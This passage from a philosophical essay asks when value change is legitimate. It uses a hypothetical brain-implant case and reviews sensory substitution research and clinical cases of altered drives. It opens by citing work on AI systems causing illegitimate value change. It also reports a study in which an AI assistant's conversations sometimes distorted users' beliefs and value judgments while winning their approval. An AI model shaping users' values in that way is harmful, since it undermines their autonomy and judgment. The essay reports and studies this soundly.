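Nora Ammann judges a value change only by whether the process was acceptable, not by whether the new value is worth having. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind. In one example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens until he loves it. Elsa comes to love it because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Finley has no interest in jazz until a video site keeps recommending it, and Ammann considers his case mixed.

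Writers on the subject propose four main conditions:

- The person consents. Ammann asks how far she directed the process herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Akhlaghi, who defends a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience in order to discover who they will become.
- She understands what is happening. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, treat false beliefs about reality as one way of losing power over one's life. Another is making value judgments that are not authentically one's own.
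- She can stop or go back. Ammann wants her to be able to slow, halt or redirect the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls for disclosure, reversibility and a way to contest the influence, and makes these requirements stricter as the influence grows stronger.
- Nobody manipulates her. This is Ammann's complaint about the cult. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences, and how fast.

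The second condition has to mean that she knows what is being done to her, who is doing it and where it usually leads. If it required her to understand the new value, Callard's music student would fail it. Consent at the start is not enough, since Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely.

The ability to stop is not always desirable either. One commenter on Ammann's posts imagines a hanging bridge where anyone who stops halfway risks injury. Similarly, someone might be glad to have begun and finished a change in her values, but suffer if she abandoned it in the middle.

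Kanwal and Tran add that the person should endorse the whole course of the change, going by the preferences she has at the end. An implant that changed her values and also made her approve of the change would pass this test, so the other conditions would have to rule it out.

Applying this view requires knowing how a person's values changed as well as what they became. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines what an AI should learn from people whose moral preferences shift over time. It concludes that we need to understand why preferences changed before deciding which changes to follow. Ana's friend could not tell from a list of her choices before and after surgery whether Ana had learned something or been manipulated.

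### Ten approved steps

A person could satisfy these conditions at every stage and still end up somewhere she would never have agreed to go. Suppose the clinic offers Ana ten small upgrades, one a year. Each leaves her original values with 90% of the weight they had in her decisions the year before, and gives the rest to new concerns. Every year she reads the documents, thinks it over and freely agrees. The weight left on her original values at the end is

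0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

They fall below half at the seventh upgrade. Ana approved each upgrade as she took it, but she did not approve the end result when she agreed to the first one.

This does not prove that anything went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes people gradually. No single smile, coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance is transformative, yet decades later each partner may have preferences and plans that neither could have imagined. But gradual change can also be disastrous. Another commenter on Ammann's posts describes a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the taker 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting. The marriage and the pills could involve the same number of steps of the same size, so we cannot distinguish them by checking only whether each self approved the next step.

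Callard's account does slightly better, because she distinguishes aspiring from drifting. An aspirant is trying to grasp a particular value. If Ana accepted each upgrade only because it seemed a small improvement, she was drifting, even if she read the documents carefully.

Approval at the time may also be a poor safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But Sharma and colleagues warn that small distortions can compound, because someone who acts on values that are not her own may end up in circumstances that reflect those values.

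#### Comparing her with the first Ana

The clinic could refuse any upgrade that would leave the original values with less than 70% of the weight. Ana would then have to stop after three upgrades, with her original values at about 73%. This rule assumes that Ana's original values are the right standard, as defenders of present values believe. It would also stop someone whose new love of music was displacing her old interests, which is the kind of change Ammann wants to protect.

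*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes comparing Ana's preferences with how they would have developed without the intervention. If ten ordinary years would have left 80% of the weight on her original values, only the difference between 80% and 35% would count against the upgrades. Kanwal and Tran would limit both the difference at each step and the total over time. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. For example, the clinic could give Ana the same power-line decisions every year.

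This allows for ordinary growth, but it assumes that someone can estimate how Ana would have changed without upgrades, and that this baseline is acceptable. If she would otherwise have become steadily more selfish, staying close to the baseline would not be an achievement.

#### Reversible trials

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ullmann-Margalit's advice to ease into large decisions and keep them revocable, as when a couple live together before marrying. Ana could try an implant for a month. But if she had to ask the clinic to remove it, she would be deciding while the implant was still affecting her. It would be better if the implant switched itself off after a month and Ana decided a week later whether to turn it back on.

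A trial like this assumes that switching off the device restores her old standards as well as her old sensations. With it off, she might still crave the depot or have lost interest in her friend. The trial also assumes that any important change will show within a month. Each of the ten upgrades could also pass its own trial, because each time Ana would return only to the values she had the year before. To test the whole series, the clinic would have to switch off all ten at once and then ask her. Even that would work only if she could still recover her original standards after ten years of living with the upgrades.

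#### Outside review

Ana could also ask other people to compare her current values with a record of what she cared about at the start. If their own values had changed in the same way, they might not notice the change in hers. They would also have to judge whether a value they might not understand was growth or corruption. Callard's music student has teachers who already love music, but the first person with a magnetic sense would have no such mentor.

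Reviewers could check the procedure more easily, because they do not have to feel magnetism to find out whether the clinic hid a side effect, whether Ana could have stopped, or whether the company planned all ten upgrades from the start and told her only about the first. If it did, she consented to each upgrade, but the company deceived her about where they would lead.

### Whether a sudden implant could qualify

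Surgery that takes an afternoon could be part of a much longer process of aspiration. Thomason notes that Callard sees a "let's go for it" moment, such as deciding to have a child, as part of a longer journey. Prospective parents imagine the life, read about it and watch other people's children. Ana could do much the same before getting the compass implant. Afterwards, she might spend months at the tram depot, unsure what she was looking for, before she began to find the field beautiful. The surgery would have given her access to the patterns, but she would still have done the work of learning to value them.

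The pleasure implant seems less likely to qualify, because the surgeons would supply the response that an aspirant works to develop. Callard told Marshall she thinks values cannot simply be "poured into" people, though she admitted she did not yet have an argument for this. If she is right, the implant might give Ana a craving but not a value, even if she had wanted the operation for years.

A temporary implant might be different. Suppose it made magnetic patterns pleasant for a few weeks, as coffee might keep the music student awake, and its effect then gradually faded. If Ana still found the patterns interesting once the pleasure had gone, the implant would have worked more like a teacher whose help she needs less and less. Her interest could still be a habit that the pleasure had trained into her, so she would have to ask whether she could now see anything in the patterns that she had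 missed before.

### Schooling and puberty

Ordinary growing up fails several of the conditions. Children do not consent to puberty or fully understand it beforehand, and they cannot simply decide to stop it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, which makes novelty and social approval matter more to them. Yet nobody thinks an adult's romantic desires lack authority because he never agreed to have them.

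A defender of the conditions could say that they apply only when somebody deliberately brings about the change. But doctors sometimes give hormones to teenagers whose puberty is late, and the resulting desires seem no less the teenagers' own. The defender could also reply that the hormones only restore the usual course of development, which is the baseline. This explains why puberty and the pleasure implant are judged differently, but it relies on the judgment that the usual course is a good one, which the way the values changed does not establish by itself.

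Schooling is deliberate, and young children cannot refuse it. Callard accepts that other people manage our early ethical development, and Sharma and colleagues say it is appropriate for children to defer to their parents. Callard thinks that by college, students should be aspirants, and that their teachers should not instill values in them as if they were small children or treat them as customers who already know what they want.

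The compulsion in childhood may be excusable because good schooling helps people question what they learned there. A girl who has to study history can later use it to argue that her teachers taught it badly. This suggests judging a change by whether it leaves someone better able to reconsider it, even if she could not consent to it at the time. Greater intelligence does better than the pleasure implant by that test too, because the implant might make Ana less willing to question her love of magnetic patterns.

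## Whether a new sense brings new values

The views about who should judge differ most when a change alters what a person cares about, so it matters how often a new sense does that. Nobody has an implant quite like Ana's, but people have learned to use new channels of information through their skin and ears, and doctors have given sight to people who grew up without it.

### How touch can do the work of sight

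Sensory substitution delivers the information of one sense through another, usually by turning camera images into touch or sound. Paul Bach-y-Rita, an American neuroscientist, began studying such systems in 1963. In his best-known version, a blind person sat in a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating pins in its back. Each pin vibrated when its part of a television camera's picture was bright, so a white circle in front of the camera produced a vibrating circle on the person's back.

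Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 1969. Their paper, excerpted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, reports that six blind people trained extensively with the system. To these people, the information seemed to come from in front of the camera, not from the pins. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* calls this distal attribution and adds that some trained users say they no longer feel the vibrations on their bodies.

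*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reports experiments with a larger group, which included 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. The researchers asked some of them to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, they still scored close to chance after 60 trials. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and the researchers corrected their mistakes, they got every answer right, in a second or less, by the third block of 18 trials.

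When the camera was still, people described feelings on their backs, but when they moved it themselves, they described objects in front of them. This is probably because their own movements changed the pattern in a regular way. If a user turns the camera left, the image slides right across her skin, as the image of a stationary object in front of her would.

Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory Substitution*, describe a much simpler device that depends on the same principle. A blindfolded person wears a single light sensor on one finger and in the other hand holds a vibrator that buzzes whenever the sensor receives enough light. After a few minutes of moving her arm, she can point to a lamp and say roughly how far away it is. If she stops moving, she no longer perceives an object in space.

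White and colleagues gave seven people who had been blind from birth more than 40 hours of training each. At first they might need 15 minutes to identify an object such as a telephone, but by the fifth attempt they often needed only ten seconds. Some ducked when a sudden zoom made the image expand. One of the seven was a psychologist who had spent years teaching students that objects look larger as they come closer. When he first felt this happen on his back, it was a revelation. This is a small example of what Paul calls an epistemically transformative experience, but nothing in their report suggests that it changed what he cared about.

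Much of what people did with the system was a new way to pursue goals they already had. A blind man tried it on an electronics assembly line, where he pressed his abdomen against a smaller set of vibrators to inspect tiny parts through a camera. He could do the job, but he was slower than the other workers and tired sooner.

### Recognition without feeling

Trained users were often disappointed that the images they perceived through the device lacked emotional content. Bach-y-Rita's main account of this is on page 509 of *Sensory Substitution and Qualia*, his chapter in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). Well-trained users could describe the details of a wife's or girlfriend's face, but felt no emotion when they explored it. Two blind university students could also describe Playboy centerfolds, but felt none of the response that their sighted classmates had told them about.

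The evidence comes from two students and some people who explored a partner's face. Bach-y-Rita does not say how many people did this, and he describes no measure of their emotions. Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) repeat the observation in *Seeing with the Brain* and add that the partner's face "created an unpleasant response" because it conveyed no feeling.

The device gave these users another way to perceive partners they already loved, but their feelings did not extend to what they perceived through it, and they acquired no new value. If that is typical, a new sense may not even extend an old concern to a new object, let alone create a concern that nobody has had before.

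Their disappointment also suggests that their standards had not changed. They had hoped for the pleasures that sighted people talk about, and they noticed when the device failed to provide them. If the device had also changed their standards, they might have been content. Their complaints seem more trustworthy than the approval of someone with a pleasure implant.

Some people enjoyed what they perceived, although the chapter in Noe and Thompson's collection describes complaints about missing emotion as more frequent. Children enjoyed perceiving a candle flame for the first time, especially when they blew on it and felt it flicker. A newly married student took great pleasure in exploring kitchen tools and the baking of a cake, and another was delighted to understand the layout of a traffic intersection. They all took a familiar kind of pleasure in something they had not been able to perceive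 before. Ana's love of the tram depot would be similar if she loved it for its beauty.

Another exception was a man who had lost all feeling in his hands through leprosy. He wore a glove with fingertip sensors that relayed touch to the skin of his forehead, and he was very pleased when he could feel himself touching his wife. He presumably knew what touching someone felt like before he fell ill, so the glove may have revived an old association. Most of the people who explored their partners' faces through the camera, by contrast, had never seen a face.

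Philosophers normally use "qualia" for what an experience is like, such as the look of red, but Bach-y-Rita often uses it for the experience's emotional value. People can have one without the other. In *Recruitment of occipital cortex during sensory substitution training*, Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011) trained 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people with a tactile device for three months. Seven of the blind participants spontaneously reported visual sensations such as flashes of light. These seven gained a new kind of experience, but they did not necessarily find the flashes beautiful or want more of them.

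### Why the feeling might be missing

The simplest explanation is that the picture was too poor. In *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*, Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues cite a 2001 study of a tactile device in which trained users had an average visual acuity of 20/430, meaning they had to be 20 feet from something that people with normal sight can make out from 430 feet. Bach-y-Rita, quoted in Discover (1993), said that recognizing a face could also take a minute, which was fine in a laboratory but not in ordinary life. Someone who needs a minute to make out a spouse's face might well feel less than someone who sees it at once.

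Suarez and colleagues doubt that a sharper picture would be enough. They imagine a device that turns smells into images. Because smell carries much less information than sight, the device could show everything the nose detects. Yet looking at the image for a rose seems unlikely to give the pleasure of smelling one. This intuition is plausible, but nobody had tested such a device in this way, and people might grow fond of the image after years of use.

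Bach-y-Rita compared the problem to swearing in a language learned as an adult. A student can know what a curse word means and still not feel its force, because she did not grow up hearing people use it in anger. He hoped that feelings would develop with long use, especially in people who started using a device as babies, and suggested that an hour a day or less might be enough. He mentioned a blind infant with a substitution device who smiled as his mother approached. But babies smile at their mothers anyway, so this is weak evidence that the device had acquired emotional meaning.

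Lenay and colleagues think the new signals lacked emotional value because users had no one to share them with. Users tried the device alone, surrounded by sighted researchers who perceived the room differently. Lenay and colleagues argue that things acquire emotional value through a shared history, and that it would have been more surprising if a new signal had come with such value. On this account, Ana would be more likely to come to love magnetic fields if she had friends who could also feel them and argued with her about which ones were worth visiting, but the first person with the implant would have no such friends.

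If the explanation is poor resolution, a better implant could quickly affect Ana's feelings. But if feelings depend on childhood or shared history, even a perfect compass implant might leave an adult's values mostly unchanged for years.

As a shortcut, Suarez and colleagues propose pairing things that ought to be pleasant with signals that users already enjoy. A device that turns images into sound could play a lovely chord whenever its camera pointed at a lilac. Designers could fix these pairings in advance, but Suarez and colleagues prefer letting each user choose them. They leave open whether users would come to enjoy the lilac itself or only the chord.

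This would add something like a motivational module to a sensory one, since the designers could have paired the same chord with a garbage can. That may be harmless for someone who wants to share a pleasure that most people already have. It would be more worrying in Ana's case, because people have no established response to magnetic fields for the designers to copy.

### A belt that marks north

Some devices provide information that human senses do not. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023) describes people with small magnets in their fingertips. The magnets tug on nearby nerves when they enter an electromagnetic field. People compare the field around a power transformer to an invisible bubble whose shape they can explore by moving a hand, and they find other shapes around microwave ovens and computer fans. Ana would feel something similar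 at the tram depot, but these descriptions of what people perceive do not establish whether anyone has come to care about the fields.

Researchers know more about the feelSpace belt, developed at the University of Osnabrück in Germany. The belt has a ring of small vibrators, and the one closest to magnetic north vibrates. As the wearer turns, the vibration moves around her waist so that it keeps pointing north.

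In the first study, Nagel, Carl and colleagues' *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005), four adults trained with the belt for six weeks. They became better at finding their way back to a starting point, and two reported a change in the quality of their experience. *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, Koenig and colleagues, 2014) followed two groups over seven weeks. Nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours, and five others did the same amount of outdoor navigation without one. Eight of the nine said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the five did.

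The participants described a stronger sense of where places were in relation to one another and to themselves, including places they could not see. They did not describe a feeling of magnetism. One participant said that "space is getting wider and deeper". Another said that always knowing where north was gave them a feeling of security.

König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gave the same 14 people a series of physical and behavioral tests:

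- **Sleep.** Belt wearers had more REM sleep on the first night after training began than they had before it. This is consistent with learning a skill, as other studies have found more REM sleep after people or animals practice one.
- **Brain activity.** Scans during a virtual navigation task showed changes after training in areas involved in touch, movement and navigation.
- **Finding the way back.** Participants walked a winding path of about 20 meters while remembering numbers, then tried to return to the start. The belt produced no significant improvement.
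- **Questionnaires.** Belt wearers' ratings of their spatial perception rose by 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, or about two thirds of a point between the first and seventh weeks. The ratings of the other group did not rise significantly.

Belt wearers also came to trust their navigation more, although they did no better on the walking test. The test may have been too small in scale to show the belt's benefits, because the walk took less than a minute and people can rely on their ordinary sense of balance and movement over such a short distance. If the belt really didn't help, the result might be a reason for caution about enhanced people's testimony, since someone can feel more capable without being so.

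Expectations could also have affected the reports. The researchers asked both groups to pay attention to how they perceived space, but the comparison group had no belt, so everyone knew who was supposed to be developing a new sense. A better comparison group would wear belts that vibrated in a misleading or meaningless way.

Later work gives stronger evidence that the belt is useful. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023), 27 people trained with it for six weeks, then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours. They learned the town's directions and layout more accurately than 26 people without the belt, though individuals differed greatly. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* (2021) followed 11 blind people for seven weeks and found that they felt less discomfort at junctions and in open spaces.

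Most of these benefits are new means to old goals, because the wearers already wanted to find their way and feel safe. They might also have come to enjoy the sense of a wider space, and Suarez and colleagues mention that some wearers found the belt pleasurable. But a wearer can enjoy the vibration without valuing north, and none of the wearers quoted by König and colleagues said that facing north mattered for its own sake or gave up anything to do it.

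The belt gives the unenhanced Ana some reassurance that a sense of direction would not radically change her life, but a different sense still might. North is a single, simple piece of information with obvious practical uses. A sense that let her perceive thousands of intricate patterns, as hearing does, would give her much more to become attached to.

### Testing whether a signal has joined perception

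A person could use a new signal the way a pilot reads a dial, without perceiving the world any differently. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for distinguishing this kind of use from a change in perception. Nardini and Scheller's group at Durham University measures how well people use the signal, how their brains represent it and what the experience is like.

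The first measurement depends on the fact that two imperfect signals can be better than one. Suppose Ana is trying to locate a cable behind a wall. She can hear it hum, and she can feel its field through the compass implant. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the best possible combination has this variance:

σ² = (σ₁² × σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of her hearing and her magnetic sense. If each is 10 centimeters, the combined variance is (100 × 100) / 200 = 50, so her typical error when she uses both is about 7 centimeters. If she used only one, it would be 10. An error between 7 and 10 would suggest she was combining them, but not perfectly.

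People in such experiments combine new signals with familiar ones, often after little training, and rely less on a signal when it becomes less reliable. But they can fall short of the best possible result, and they do not always merge the signals automatically, the way people sometimes do with familiar senses.

For the second measurement, the researchers scan people's brains and test whether activity in each area reveals which signal the person received. In early results from one participant, they could detect a familiar visual cue to depth in the primary visual areas, a new sound cue in the primary auditory areas, and the combination of the two in later processing areas. To study experience, they interview people in detail about particular moments. At first, people often noticed the two cues one after the other, but after training the cues could merge into a single experience.

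Ana could pass all these tests without caring about magnetic fields any more than she did before. The implant might make her more accurate, and she might feel the cable directly in the wall but see it only as something to repair. Bach-y-Rita's users perceived faces in the space in front of them but felt nothing for those faces.

People can also care about a signal that has not joined perception in this way. Suarez and colleagues report that some users of the vOICe, a device that turns camera images into sound, find some of its sounds beautiful. Those users are enjoying the sound, as they might enjoy music, rather than the scene in front of the camera. To find out whether Ana had a new value, researchers would also have to measure what she cares about.

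### People who gained sight or color

Restoring a natural sense is a different kind of test, because it can provide much richer information than a vibrating belt does. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963), by Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace, describes one of the best-known cases. The patient, S.B., lost his sight at ten months old and regained it through surgery at 52. He learned to recognize many objects and could tell the time from a clock within days.

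According to Suarez and colleagues' summary, S.B. could recognize facial expressions, but they conveyed no emotion to him. Sightseeing bored him, and he preferred to sit in the dark. Lenay and colleagues' explanation is harder to apply to his case than to laboratory devices, since he could look at things with other people for as long as he liked. However, he had been unable to do so for the previous half century.

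His eyesight may also have been worse than his achievements suggest. A letter in an appendix to the study argued that when S.B. first saw his wife, he could have made out little more than whether she was "long and thin" or "short and round". Its author based this on 66 earlier cases in which people born blind had operations. If that is right, S.B.'s early lack of feeling could have the same cause as the poor tactile pictures.

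Yet sight did affect how S.B. evaluated things. Gregory and Wallace wrote that he found the world drab and that flaking paint and other blemishes upset him. This was a familiar kind of displeasure, directed at new things. He also grew depressed, and they thought his achievements as a blind man had come to seem trivial to him once he could see what sighted people did with ease.

This last change resembles what Agar fears. S.B. came to think less of a life he had been proud of because he now compared it with other lives, though he did not acquire an alien goal. Ana could react similarly if her new sense made her old skills seem clumsy. Still, S.B. was one man, and the public attention and the difficulty of learning to see at 52 could also have made him unhappy.

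Color vision is a more limited comparison. People born with achromatopsia have cone cells that do not work properly, so they see mostly in blurry shades of gray. In 2023, Ayelet McKyton and colleagues reported on four patients who received gene therapy in one eye for one form of the condition. The patients did not describe a dramatic change in their vision, and they showed no color vision on standard tests. But red objects on a dark background looked different to them, and in specially designed tests they could detect color only with the treated eye.

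So far, the patients have gained only a faint new ability to perceive a difference. We can't tell from this whether people who gained full color vision as adults would come to love sunsets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that seeing color for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative, whereas gaining a whole sense might change people in ways they cannot anticipate. The patients' modest reactions are consistent with this, but their color vision is too limited to test it well.

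James Fong and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that they had shown people with ordinary vision a color outside the normal human range. The eye has three types of cone, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Natural light that stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates others. The researchers mapped individual cones in the retina and aimed tiny doses of laser light almost entirely at the medium-wavelength ones. Five people saw a very intense blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". The participants had to add white light to it before it matched the purest natural blue-green.

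Olo is much easier to anticipate than a magnetic sense. Someone who has never seen it can start from teal and imagine a stronger version, much as a babysitter might imagine parenthood by extrapolating from babysitting. If that person then found olo beautiful, they would be applying an existing concern for beauty to a new color. The experiment tested whether people saw a new color, not whether they cared about it afterwards.

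### What a study of values would need

In these studies, only the evidence about new means to old goals is reasonably good. Some people enjoyed or disliked things they could not perceive before, but most of that evidence is anecdotal. No one in these reports clearly acquired a new final value.

That absence would mean more if researchers had been looking for new values. In the belt study, König and colleagues analyzed 13 statements that wearers rated each week, on matters such as how streets relate to each other, whether the wearer felt safe in a new place and whether she still noticed the vibration. None was about whether anything had become more or less important to her. A wearer could have begun to prefer houses that face north, or lost interest in an old hobby, without affecting her score.

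Seven weeks may also be too short for a new sense to change what people value. König and colleagues cite research on people who lost their sight later in life and were still noticing changes in their perception after several years of using a device that turns images into sound. It could take even longer for those changes to affect what people care about, just as few listeners love a kind of music the first time they hear it. The belt wearers were also healthy young adults who already enjoyed hiking or cycling, so they had an obvious use for a sense of direction. Children, or adults with different interests, might respond differently.

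Researchers studying the compass implant could ask Ana before the operation what matters to her and what she would give up for it, then ask her again over several years. They could compare her with people whose implants gave scrambled signals. If she began visiting the tram depot, they could test whether she would accept a substitute, such as a pill that produced the same pleasure. They would also need to track her friendships and older interests, because she might not notice that those had become less important to her.

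## Whether a new drive wins approval regardless of its worth

Even if the compass implant left Ana's values alone, the pleasure implant would give her a new drive. If it also made her approve of that drive, her friend could learn very little from her approval about whether the drive was worth having. This is the contamination problem. Nobody sells a pleasure implant, but doctors already change people's drives, often as a side effect of treatment. Their patients provide some evidence about whether a drug or an electrode that gives people a drive also makes them approve of it.

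### Wanting, liking and endorsing

A person wants something if she is motivated to get it, and likes it if she enjoys it once she has it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. The rats would not seek food, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Many neuroscientists therefore connect dopamine more closely with wanting than with liking.

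People endorse a want or a liking when they approve of it on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he did not. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* discusses Frankfurt's addict alongside people who lost control of their impulses during deep brain stimulation. One was a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and his family two days after surgery, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current. He evidently wanted the towels, but this does not show that he would have enjoyed having them or that he thought stealing them was a good idea.

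The pleasure implant might likewise affect what Ana wants, likes and endorses to different degrees. If it changed only what she wanted, she might keep going to the tram depot and wonder why. If it also changed what she liked, she would enjoy her evenings there but might still wish she had spent them with her friend. The implant would bias her approval only if it also changed what she endorsed.

Doctors can alter what people want and like because the brain's circuits for movement, mood and reward lie close together and share chemicals. Parkinson's disease makes movement slow and stiff by killing cells that produce dopamine. Dopamine agonists, a common treatment, imitate dopamine in reward circuits as well as in those for movement. Surgeons can also stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement but also connects to areas involved in emotion. *Proceedings of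 the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* summarizes experiments in which stimulating this structure made Parkinson's patients respond more positively on an emotional task. Stimulation through the lowest contacts on the electrode also made them more willing to take risks.

A better mood could affect whether someone endorses her desires without changing any of them. Someone who feels wonderful may approve of most things about her life, including whatever the electrode has made her want.

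### Gambling on dopamine agonists

The largest study of altered drives among these patients is DOMINION, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. It covered 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada. They then interviewed them about four disorders. A drug manufacturer supported the study. The medical news site MDedge reported these results from an earlier conference presentation:

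| Current disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, about one in ten patients taking them had a disorder they would otherwise have avoided. But DOMINION compared patients at a single point in time, without assigning their drugs at random. Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who might be more likely to gamble anyway.

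Later studies make this explanation less likely. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4% of those taking agonists affected and 6.9% of those not taking them. Age at diagnosis made little difference, and the disorders became more common over two years among patients taking agonists. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most such behaviors were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. If the drugs had no effect, we might have expected the opposite, since the people with the worst problems are probably the most likely to stop.

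These figures cover drives that cause trouble, so they are a poor guide to how many patients approve of their new drives. A patient who hates his new urge to gamble has a reason to mention it to an interviewer, while one who enjoys it may not think anything is wrong. Some gamblers clearly resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because a standard sign of pathological gambling is repeatedly trying and failing to stop.

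The agonists also seem to strengthen familiar desires, for money, sex, possessions and food, rather than create values that nobody has had before. This makes them less like the pleasure implant but more useful for studying contamination. A patient's family doesn't need a new sense to see that gambling away his savings was bad. If he approved of his gambling anyway, and stopped approving when he stopped taking the drug, we would have good evidence that the drug had produced his approval.

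### A taste for Johnny Cash

A Dutch patient's new enthusiasm, for the music of Johnny Cash, was more specific and did no apparent harm. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe "Mr. B.", who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years when he came to their clinic at 59. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps process reward. Within six months, his score on a standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version.

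Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to the same Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. He said there was a Cash song for every emotion, and when he played his favorites he walked back and forth and felt like the hero of a movie. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old records.

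The stimulation seems to have changed both what Mr. B. wanted to hear and what he liked. Mantione and colleagues concluded that he had not merely swapped one compulsion for another. He felt no anxiety before he listened and no distress if someone stopped him, and he enjoyed the music.

It is harder to say whether he endorsed his new taste. He was pleased with his life, but he had good reason to be pleased about his recovery, and "Mr. B. II" may refer only to that. Everything he said about Cash was also said while the stimulation was on. The most informative time to ask him would have been when the battery was dead and he was playing the Rolling Stones. If he had then said he was glad to be a Johnny Cash fan, his approval would have outlasted the liking. If he had been unable to understand why he owned Cash's records, his approval probably depended on the stimulation. Mantione and colleagues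 report what he played at those times, but not what he thought of his taste for Cash.

Nor could he have approved beforehand. He had consented to a treatment for OCD, and no doctor could have warned him about country music.

He might have become just as devoted to another singer if the radio had played a different song. But he praised particular things about Cash, such as the raw, low voice and the fast rhythm, which suggests that the music itself mattered. Mantione and colleagues also speculate that the songs suited the confident man he had become. Either way, his friends could listen to Johnny Cash and decide whether the music deserved such devotion, whereas Ana's friend could not sense a magnetic field to judge its worth.

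### A choice between mania and immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes another Dutch case, in which stimulation changed a patient's judgment as well as his desires, and his doctors had to decide which state to trust. The patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, he entered the hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and was no longer mentally competent. A mood stabilizer did not help.

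Doctors can often end this kind of mania by reducing the current or moving it to a higher contact on the electrode, as *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* explains. Adjusting this man's stimulation restored a normal mood, insight and the capacity to judge, but made his Parkinson's symptoms much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note that his doctors had less and less room for adjustment as the disease progressed.

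Ethicists who retell the story report that he had to choose between a nursing home, where he would be lucid but bedridden, and a psychiatric ward, where he would be mobile but manic. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was turned down and he was competent. He chose the ward, and they had him legally admitted.

The doctors' decision does not fit neatly with a rule that favors either the earlier or the later self. The lucid man they consulted came after the manic one who had run up the debts, but before the manic one who would live on the ward. They listened to him because he was competent to decide. He was also fairly close to being one of Mill's judges, since he had lived in both states, although he may not have remembered the mania clearly.

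He could have thought mania a terrible condition and still preferred it to lying in bed, so his choice was not an endorsement of it. If the doctors had asked him while he was manic, he might well have given the same answer, but it would have been worth much less because he lacked insight into his condition. This is the clearest of the clinical cases in which a device impaired the judgment the patient needed to evaluate its effects. It is also an extreme one, and his family and creditors could tell that something had gone wrong.

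### When a drug takes a desire away

Doctors can also weaken a drive. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* mentions a woman with OCD who quit smoking and lost a lot of weight after surgeons stimulated her nucleus accumbens, though it is unclear whether the stimulation was directly responsible. The evidence is much better for semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the hormone GLP-1 and reduces appetite. Many people who took it to lose weight noticed they also wanted less alcohol.

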